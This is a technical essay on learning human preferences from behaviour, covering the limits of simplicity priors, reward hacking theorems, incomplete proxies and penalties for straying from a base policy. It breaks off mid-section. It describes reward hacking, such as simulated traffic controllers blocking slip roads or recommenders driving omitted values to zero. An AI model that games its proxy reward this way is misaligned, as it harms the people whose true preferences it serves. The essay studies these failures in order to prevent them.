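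Further choices from the same environment can help the observer decide how strongly to prefer simpler rewards, because a reward that fits noise or leaves out a real preference will predict those choices badly. But the observer cannot use them to tell whether the chosen measure of simplicity is right, because a right and a wrong reward can predict them equally well, as in the two-state example.

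## Can simplicity separate an agent's goals from its mistakes?

So far, an observer who prefers simple rewards has also known how the agent turns its reward into choices, but observers of people rarely know this. When a smoker who says they want to quit lights another cigarette, the observer has to decide whether the smoker wants it or is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't settle this by looking for the simplest combination of goals and mistakes that explains everything the smoker does. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

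### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward R paired with a planner p, their term for the behavioural model. The reward is what the agent wants, and the planner covers everything about how the agent pursues it, including its biases. The agent's policy is p(R). The soft-optimal model is one possible planner, but the observer doesn't know which planner the agent has. To keep the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

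Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward R, some planner turns R into π. The proof is that one planner outputs π whatever the reward is. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Watching the agent in more environments may not help. In the two-state example, suppose the agent presses button B at first, and button A after the buttons swap effects. If the observer knows that the agent is optimal, this shows that the agent wants to be in state B. Otherwise, the observer can't rule out that the agent wants to be in state A and always picks the worst available action. Such an agent would also head for state B in both environments, and in any other environment the observer might try.

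### How much a helper could lose

A machine that acts on the agent's behalf needs some idea of the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that without one, no policy is safe. For any policy π and starting state s, if the rewards can take any values between −1 and 1,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

Here Reg is regret. The right side is half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

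The bound follows from comparing the losses of a policy π under R and −R, where R is the reward with the largest gap between the best and worst returns. Under R, π's loss is the difference between the best return and its own. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so π's loss is the difference between its own return and the worst one, both measured under R. The two losses add up to the gap, so at least one is half of it or more.

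In the two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.5, returns lie between −2 and 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A machine that always chooses B has a regret of 4 if the agent gets −1 for each choice of B and 1 for each choice of A. A machine that starts in A and presses buttons at random has a regret of at most 2.5. No policy can guarantee a regret below 2.

Everitt and colleagues proved the result for a machine whose reward signal may be corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an agent whose planner may be faulty. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, published reviews with it. One reviewer wrote that an earlier draft presented this theorem as new, and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

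Theorems of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, show that no method works well if every possibility is equally likely. Researchers usually get around them by assuming that simpler possibilities are more likely. The question is whether that assumption can also separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

### Measuring simplicity by program length

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. This measure covers every kind of regularity that a program can exploit, so it is more general than counting non-zero rewards or features. No algorithm can compute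 it in general, but one can still prove things about it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but this constant can be as large as we like. For example, someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward of one particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which a few basic operations have short programs.

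An observer can favour simpler pairs by giving each one a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its program. A pair whose program is ten bits longer than another's then starts out about a thousand times less likely.

### Three explanations that are almost as short as any

Suppose an agent always chooses B. The table shows five pairs that produce this policy, and what a machine would do if it tried to maximise the reward in each.

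| Planner | Reward | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | 1 per step in B (the true reward) | Goes to B and stays |
| Always chooses B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each choice of B | Chooses B, even if that leads to A |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each choice of B | Chooses A |
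| Minimises return | −1 per step in B | Goes to A and stays |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. Each pair only re-encodes the whole policy, the first in the planner and the other two in the reward. We can build such pairs for any agent, however complicated.

We can also build the degenerate pairs with short programs. We start with the shortest program for any pair that fits the agent's behaviour, and run its planner on its reward to get the policy. A few more instructions wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and set the reward to zero. This gives a program for the first degenerate pair that is only those few instructions longer than the shortest possible one. For the second pair, the extra instructions define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third pair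 needs the same instructions plus two changes of sign.

This argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7. If each of these conversions adds at most c bits in a given language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Proposition 8 covers the last row of the table. If the reward changes sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged. Reversing both again restores the original pair, so in a reasonable language a pair and its negative differ in length by at most c bits. In a common and harmless example, a chess program can maximise a number that is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or minimise a number that is −1 for a win and 1 for a loss. Someone who took the second number to be the program's reward would conclude that its goal is to lose and that it always fails to do so.

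The proofs of both propositions follow almost directly from the definition of a reasonable language. How much the propositions show depends on how large c is in practice. c seems small, since picking the best action takes a loop and a comparison in most languages. In the NIPS reviews, the same reviewer still asked for upper limits on the constants in the draft, because the number of pairs that count as about equally simple grows exponentially with them.

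### The step without a proof

A degenerate pair can be close to the shortest and still be much less probable than the shortest under a simplicity prior. If the true pair is the shortest and a degenerate pair is 20 bits longer, the prior favours the true pair by about a million to one. All the pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so no later observation changes those odds. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity selects a degenerate pair therefore also requires that the pair people would consider reasonable be clearly longer than the degenerate one. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it.

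The first concerns how much information a reasonable pair contains. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, a bias called anchoring. A reasonable planner for such people must include the bias, its size for each person and product, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer can use a planner and a reward to compute the agent's regret in every state, which gives a complete map of its mistakes. This map is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the first two agents never make a mistake and the third makes the same one at every step.

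Their second argument is that the policy does not already contain this information. Two people who know exactly what someone does can still disagree about whether it is rational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing the opposing arguments. If judgements about rationality depend on culture and mood, then specifying one set of them takes extra bits.

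Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour. Economists' idea of revealed preference, that people want whatever they choose, is simple and often useful, but it treats every mistake as something the person wanted.

One NIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people. Another thought the draft had not justified its assumption that the map of mistakes is complex even when the policy is known, but found the researchers' later explanation convincing.

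### Could the true pair be the shortest program?

Critics of the paper reply that a planner-reward pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for that behaviour may run the same planner on the same reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the true pair plus the instructions that convert it into a degenerate form.

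Whether this is plausible depends on the agent. A chess program that searches for winning moves is a few pages long, but it determines a move in an enormous number of positions. Searching for a win is probably the shortest way to describe all those moves, so the degenerate pairs would have to run the search and then ignore the reward. But for the agent that always chooses B, "choose B" is shorter than any program that compares the long-term returns of different plans, so a degenerate pair is simpler.

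People fall somewhere in between, and very small differences in program length would decide which pair the prior favours. Suppose that the shortest program for a person's behaviour has a million bits, and that rewriting it as a degenerate pair takes 50 more. If that program already consists of the true planner and reward, the prior favours them over the degenerate pair by 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) to one. If instead the program describes a tangle of habits and drives, and specifying which parts are goals takes another 1,000 bits, the prior favours the degenerate pair by 2⁹⁵⁰ to one, although the true pair is less than 0.1% longer.

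Defenders of the paper reply that the true pair generates both the policy and the map of mistakes, so its program must be at least as long as the shortest one that generates both. If there is no simple way to compute the map from the policy, the true pair must be longer than the policy alone, while the degenerate pairs are not. Critics object that this assumes what it should prove. If the shortest program for the policy contains the true planner and reward, then the map is simple to extract from that program. No one has found a simple way to compute the map from the policy, which is some evidence that none exists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs.

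The critics also argue that the same reasoning would undermine the search for physical laws. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour with a planner and a reward. Physics has degenerate explanations too. One has empty initial conditions and a law that specifies exactly what happens at every moment. Another puts the entire history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation, yet most people trust simplicity to find the real laws.

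A physicist often only needs to predict what will happen, and every pair of laws and conditions that generates the right history does that equally well. Someone who wants to help a person, however, needs to know the reward on its own, because copying the person's behaviour would copy the mistakes too. Physicists do need to separate laws from conditions to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, but they can set up new conditions in a laboratory and see whether the same laws hold. An observer of people can rarely run the equivalent test, which would mean giving the same planner a different reward.

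The comparison with physics also depends on there being a real division between goals and mistakes. The brain didn't evolve as a planner attached to a reward. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many parts, none of which is clearly the reward. The observer would then need a criterion other than simplicity to decide which parts to serve and which to correct.

The conjecture therefore remains open, and Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that simplicity will select a degenerate pair for people. Their result about signs does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair is the shortest in one reasonable language, its negative is almost as short and may be shorter in another. Depending on the language, an observer who relied on program length alone could mistake what a person most wants to avoid for what that person wants.

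### Assuming that people are fairly competent

One remedy, suggested by a commenter in a discussion of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, is to assume that human values are simple and that human behaviour is quite good at fulfilling them. The reply is that this gives the wrong values, because assuming simplicity pushes the observer towards concluding that people have no preferences. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies both assumptions.

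A more careful version tests the planner on goals other than the agent's own. A commenter on *Reward learning summary* proposes scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly drawn reward functions, with simple ones more likely to be drawn, and favouring planners with high scores. A planner that always does the same thing scores badly because its actions don't depend on the reward function it is given.

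We can try this on the two-state agent, starting in A. Suppose the random reward is equally likely to be 1 per step in A, 1 per step in B, 1 for each choice of A or 1 for each choice of B. The planner that maximises return earns 1.75 on average, while always choosing B earns 1 and minimising return earns 0.25. The rule therefore makes the zero reward and the reversed sign less plausible. But the planner that looks only at immediate reward earns 1.5 if it breaks ties at random, so the explanation that the agent likes pressing B remains almost as plausible as the true one.

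People are also not perfectly rational, and an observer whose prior favours competence will tend to interpret their regular mistakes as preferences. Such an observer would conclude that a smoker who lights another cigarette probably wants it. With a weaker prior, the observer could accept that the smoker may be making a mistake, but would need some other reason to choose between the two readings.

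### Labelled examples of bias

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of missing information a normative assumption. It is an assumption about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They compare it to the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be. They conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes.

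*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many of these assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and add some general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. The machine uses these to form rough ideas of what a preference, a belief and a bias are, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and encyclopaedias.

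All that writing would not help without the labels. Statements about what people want, such as the smoker's, don't settle the matter, because speaking is also behaviour and a machine can explain it like any other behaviour. People don't take a dishonest politician's speech as a literal account of his or her goals, and an observer who knows nothing about planners has no reason to treat other speech differently. Armstrong gives the example of a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To work out what this reveals about human preferences, a reader has to ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced and how war has changed since. Answering those questions already requires an idea of how preferences, beliefs and biases work.

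The pessimistic possibility is that the three categories are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A machine that learned from examples could then do well near those examples and make large errors everywhere else. Greater intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not help a machine classify images whose labels are wrong.

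In a comment on the same article, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may watch television every evening and yet approve of a plan to exercise. The method assumes that the same preferences lie behind both, so the difference must come from bias. Martin accepts that this would still require some labels, but perhaps far fewer. The method also can't find a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

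### Learning how people plan

Another source of information is behaviour in tasks where the observer already knows the reward. This comes close to the physicist's experiment, because it shows what the same planner does with different rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes how Shah and colleagues used such behaviour in 2019 to train a neural network that imitates the steps of a standard planning algorithm. The network learned to predict policies from known rewards. To infer the reward behind a new policy, they kept the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

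This method needs the demonstrator's whole policy, and nobody has extended it beyond small, discrete environments. Shah and colleagues gave a second algorithm that needs no known rewards but assumes the agent is nearly optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar method, then still under review, as a promising first try. That method starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

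Supervised reward inference trains a network to go directly from recordings of behaviour to rewards, without a planner. One part of the network summarises the recordings, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour need not be an attempt to do the task, so a person could just point.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm with five kinds of behaviour. In one, the arm always reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. Methods that assume competent demonstrators failed, while the new method remained nearly optimal because it had been trained on other mirrored demonstrations labelled with the correct goals. These labels provided information about the reward's sign that a preference for simplicity cannot provide.

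The next table gives results for two other kinds of behaviour. A score of 1 means the hand or object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it was on average no closer than at the start. The last column gives the best score from three methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume competence.

| Behaviour and task | Policy from inferred reward | Policy from true reward | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
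| Gestures towards the goal, moving an object | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Circles around a wrong place, reaching for a point | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| Circles around a wrong place, moving an object | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

These results came from training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for reaching fell to 0.50, and the score for moving an object fell to 0.02. If the labelled states did not cover every region that a policy might explore, the learned reward could also have false peaks that the policy could exploit.

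They prove that with enough data, the method does as well as any method could with the same recordings. The proof requires, among other things, that the network can represent the best prediction, that the reward varies continuously, and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the new cases. The robot tasks broke the continuity condition because the researchers added a sudden bonus for success. When two goals lead to the same behaviour, the method predicts their average.

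The condition on the training examples replaces the normative assumption. All the demonstrators in the experiments were programs, and they made the same kinds of mistake in training as in testing. With people, researchers would probably assign goals to volunteers, record their behaviour, and then use the trained network to interpret everyday behaviour. This works only if the volunteers adopt the assigned goals and pursue their own goals in the same way. Someone who works steadily through a short laboratory task may still put off writing a will for years. A network trained only on the laboratory task would probably infer that this person doesn't much want a will.

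### Looking inside the agent

Evidence could also come from sources other than behaviour. In another comment on Armstrong's article, Steven Byrnes asks whether a complete model of the human brain would help. He guesses that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases.

Inspecting a simple program can rule out many explanations of its behaviour. Suppose the two-state agent is a program that stores a number for each state and searches for the best plan. An observer could change the number for B from 1 to −1 and run the program again. If the agent now settles in A, the observer can rule out a planner that chooses B regardless of the reward. The observer must assume that the stored numbers are the reward, but this is a modest assumption for such a program.

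Even this experiment cannot determine the sign of the reward. The observer could read the stored numbers as rewards and assume that the planner maximises return, or reverse their sign and assume that it minimises return. Both readings predict the same result for every change the observer could make, so the observer still has to assume that the program generally achieves its goals. With a brain, the observer must also decide which of its many signals to count as the reward. A smoker's brain may contain both a craving for a cigarette and a resolution to quit, and even a perfect map of it would not show which of them a helper should serve.

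## Is a simplified reward safe to optimise?

An observer who prefers simple rewards may infer one that leaves out something the agent cares about. A machine that optimises this reward in place of the true one is using it as a proxy. The omission is harmless if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised this condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and found that simplified rewards rarely meet it.

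### Hackable rewards and simplifications

Let J₁(π) be the return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the machine has two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Two rewards are always unhackable if they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). The zero reward is therefore safe in this sense, but it is useless for choosing between policies.

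A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it turns at least one strict preference between policies into a tie and satisfies two conditions for every pair:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′)

J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′)

So a simplification may rank two policies equally when the original reward prefers one, but it can't reverse a preference or add one between policies that the original ranks equally. The definition concerns only how the reward ranks policies, so a reward with few features or a short description isn't necessarily a simplification.

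Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but is worth less (1 to 2) |
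| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but are worth less (2.5 to 3) |

The first proxy ignores the kitchen. To score higher on it, the robot must clean at least one more of the other two rooms, which makes up for losing the kitchen. The second proxy ignores two rooms, which together are worth more than the one it counts. The proxy in the last two rows counts rooms, which is safe as long as the kitchen is worth no more than 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom.

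Only the third proxy is a simplification. The first is unhackable, but it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, and these are equally good under the true values.

A hackable proxy can still have the same best policy as the true reward. A robot that fully optimised the last proxy would clean all three rooms, which is also best under the true values. The proxy would cause harm if, for example, the battery lasted long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not all three.

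### Why random choices break every simplification

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also clean a room with some probability, both safe proxies in the table become hackable. The first proxy ranks cleaning only the attic half the time above cleaning only the kitchen every time, by 0.5 to 0, but the true values are 0.5 and 1. The third proxy ranks always cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen 90% of the time, by 1 to 0.9, but the true values are 1 and 1.8.

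The same happens in every MDP, because returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, and its return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a)

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward is then a direction in this space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in that direction. Only the part of the reward that lies along possible changes in visit counts can affect the ranking. Let u₁ and u₂ be those parts of the two rewards, scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. If we move a policy's point a small distance along u₁ − u₂, its returns change in proportion to

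u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos θ and u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, one return rises and the other falls, so the rewards are hackable. If θ is zero, the rewards are equivalent.

This argument needs a policy from which a small change in any direction gives another available policy. When all stochastic policies are available, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability meets this condition. Skalse and colleagues therefore proved that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent, so every non-trivial simplification is hackable.

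The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within ε of the best return, for any positive ε, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Starting from the best policy, we can give every other action a tiny probability and lose almost no return. The resulting policy is still near-optimal, and so are its neighbours in every direction. If "near-optimal" refers to the true reward, the hackable pairs are harmless, since no two such policies differ by more than ε in true return. But a machine can measure only its return on the proxy, and a policy that is near-optimal on the proxy may have a much lower true return.

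### Policies without randomness

When only finitely many policies are available, a small change in visit counts may not lead to another one. This case includes any agent that never randomises, because an MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. To prove this, they gradually change the true reward until the ranking of some pair of policies reverses. Just before the first reversal, the pair must tie, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy.

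*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so any two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

Simplifications are harder to find because they must also keep every existing tie. Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial one:

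1. Group the policies that have the same true return.
2. Within each group, subtract one policy's visit counts from those of the others.
3. Let z be the number of independent directions among all these differences, and let D be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the whole set vary.
4. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if z ≤ D − 2.

Only D dimensions of the reward affect the ranking, and keeping the ties uses up z of them. The true reward itself accounts for one of the rest, so there must be at least one more for the reward to turn towards. (The paper's wording counts independent visit-count vectors instead of differences between them. This makes D one too large and would contradict its own example.)

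That example has the same transitions and discount factor as our two-state example, with both starting states equally likely. There are four deterministic policies. Under the true reward of 1 per step in B, always choosing B returns 1.5, staying put and alternating each return 1, and always choosing A returns 0.5. For any reward, the four returns satisfy

J(alternate) + 3J(stay put) = 2J(always A) + 2J(always B)

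If staying put and alternating remain tied, their return must be halfway between the returns of the other two. Tying any further pair would make all four returns equal. So the true reward has no non-trivial simplification, even for a machine that never randomises. The test gives the same result, since z is 1 and D is 2.

The more things a person is indifferent between, the harder it is to simplify their reward safely. Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orders (those without ties) of the four policies, and that each of these 12 has a non-trivial simplification. In the cleaning example, where D is 3, the values 1, 1.5 and 2 create no ties, so they have a simplification, but the values 1, 1 and 1 create ties in two independent directions and have none.

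### Learned rewards in new environments

If a reward fits a soft-optimal agent's whole policy under the correct behavioural model, it ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. It is therefore unhackable there, even when the machine can randomise.

This guarantee can fail in a new environment. By the theorem, a non-trivial learned reward that is no longer equivalent to the true one is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. Swapping the buttons in the two-state example reverses the ranking completely, but a much smaller change is enough to make the learned reward hackable. Suppose button B now works only half the time when pressed in state A. The table compares two policies that were tied under both rewards before this change.

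| Policy | 1 per step in B (true) | 0.5 for each press of B (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Press B in state A and A in state B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The learned reward now ranks the worse policy higher. Always pressing B is still the best policy under both rewards, so the change would harm only a machine that failed to find that policy.

A machine with exactly the right reward can make the same kind of mistake if it plans with the wrong transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this model exploitation and proves a matching theorem. Over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial transition models either rank the policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. The paper also limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the two models' transition probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation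 (half the sum of the absolute differences), and that h = 1/(1 − γ). If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, the smaller of the two gaps in return is at most

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

When δ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.5, this limit is 0.02 out of a largest possible return of 2. It rises to 0.83 out of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, and to nearly 50 out of 100 at 0.99. The same small error in the model matters much more when a machine plans far ahead.

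### Leaving out features

Hackability means only that some change could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

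Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total value rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. If it continues, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total value is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start even though the proxy has risen throughout.

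If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could be used to raise the proxy. The harm depends on how low those levels are and on the trade-offs between attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be made arbitrarily large, for every incomplete proxy, if and only if the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The result also requires that the attributes can fall far enough.

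The economic assumptions of diminishing marginal utility and rising opportunity cost help to satisfy this condition. Under the first, each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, and under the second, each extra unit uses more resources. Without them the result can fail. Suppose the designer values the unweighted sum of the attributes, and the resource limit applies to the same sum. Giving up one unit of diversity then allows exactly one more unit of revenue, so the robot can make diversity arbitrarily low without changing the total.

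An observer who prefers rewards with few features may drop a feature because it hardly varied in the demonstrations, or because its effect on the agent's choices was too small to detect. Because of diminishing returns, a feature can seem unimportant while it is plentiful and become very important once a machine has used it up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has listed those attributes. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*,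 are more pessimistic about fixed objectives. They argue that once the agent is capable enough, a safe fixed objective would require an impractical amount of information.

### Small errors and large losses

A learned reward can also fail when it includes the right features and predicts the data well. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the training data cover 10,000 situations equally often, and the learned reward is exactly right in all but one, which it overvalues by 10. Its average error is only 0.001, but a machine optimising it will go to that one situation and stay there if it can, even if the true reward there is 0.

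A low average error guarantees low regret if it is small enough compared with the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. Let e be the average absolute error and m be that share. The error for any one pair is then at most e/m. Any policy's estimated average reward per step is also wrong by at most e/m, so optimising the learned reward loses at most 2e/m per step. With 10,000 equally common pairs, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 with this bound requires an average error below 0.000005. If some pair never appears in the data, the bound gives no guarantee.

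In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe optimisation as a shift in the distribution of situations, so a reward that is accurate in training may become inaccurate. They tested how often this causes harm on grids, trees and random MDPs. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward, then optimised it increasingly strongly by lowering the temperature of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. That share depends on the mix of proxies, some of which were very close to the true reward.

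They explain this geometrically. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves the policy through it in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises at first. But when the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before this happens and a bound on the resulting regret. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for a family of methods with a single setting that controls how hard they optimise. Under general conditions, as this setting increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction once.

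### A less strict definition

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that no training process would find. The definition is also symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against the proxy. They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue this. They suggest ignoring small differences in true reward, or weighting each misranked pair by how likely training is to encounter it. They still advise against treating learned rewards as full specifications of what people want, and recommend using them to train policies in a controlled setting and then checking those policies before deployment.

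A designer of traffic control might reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on this kind of choice, requiring only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. It defines hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the optimised cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely, while other drivers waited indefinitely.

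By this definition a simplified reward can be useful without being equivalent to the true one, as long as the machine doesn't move too far from the base policy. The measure of distance is the χ² divergence between the two policies' visit distributions:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the discounted shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend on each state-action pair. If the base policy spends 1% of its time on one pair, and the new policy raises this to 10% by reducing the others in proportion, χ² is 0.82. If the new policy spends all its time there, χ² is 99. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the gain in true reward, measured in the same way, is at least

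(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The machine can move further when the correlation is higher. At r = 0.9, the new policy is certain to be an improvement if g is more than 0.44√χ². At r = 0.5, g must be more than 0.87√χ² for the same guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward. They compared it with the more common method of penalising differences in action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four simulated tasks. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

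| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Common penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the machine hacked the proxy in every task. The χ² penalty prevented this, and the machine did better than the base policy each time. The common penalty helped little in the blood glucose task, because slightly smaller doses of insulin at each step can add up to dangerous glucose levels. The comparison somewhat favours both penalties, since it uses the best strength for each, and a real designer could not use the true reward to find it.

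A simplified reward can also omit a feature of the true reward and still correlate highly with it. Suppose the true reward is the sum of two independent features, and under the base policy the second has a tenth of the first's standard deviation. A proxy that drops the second feature has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. The bound then allows large changes in behaviour, but only in situations the base policy sometimes visits. If the new policy goes anywhere the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

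### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods above start from one proxy and limit how hard or how far the machine pursues it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead have the machine treat the proxy as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that a designer tests a reward in some training environment and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there. The probability that a designer with true reward w writes down the proxy w̃ is proportional to

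exp(β × expected true return, in the training environment, of a machine that optimises w̃)

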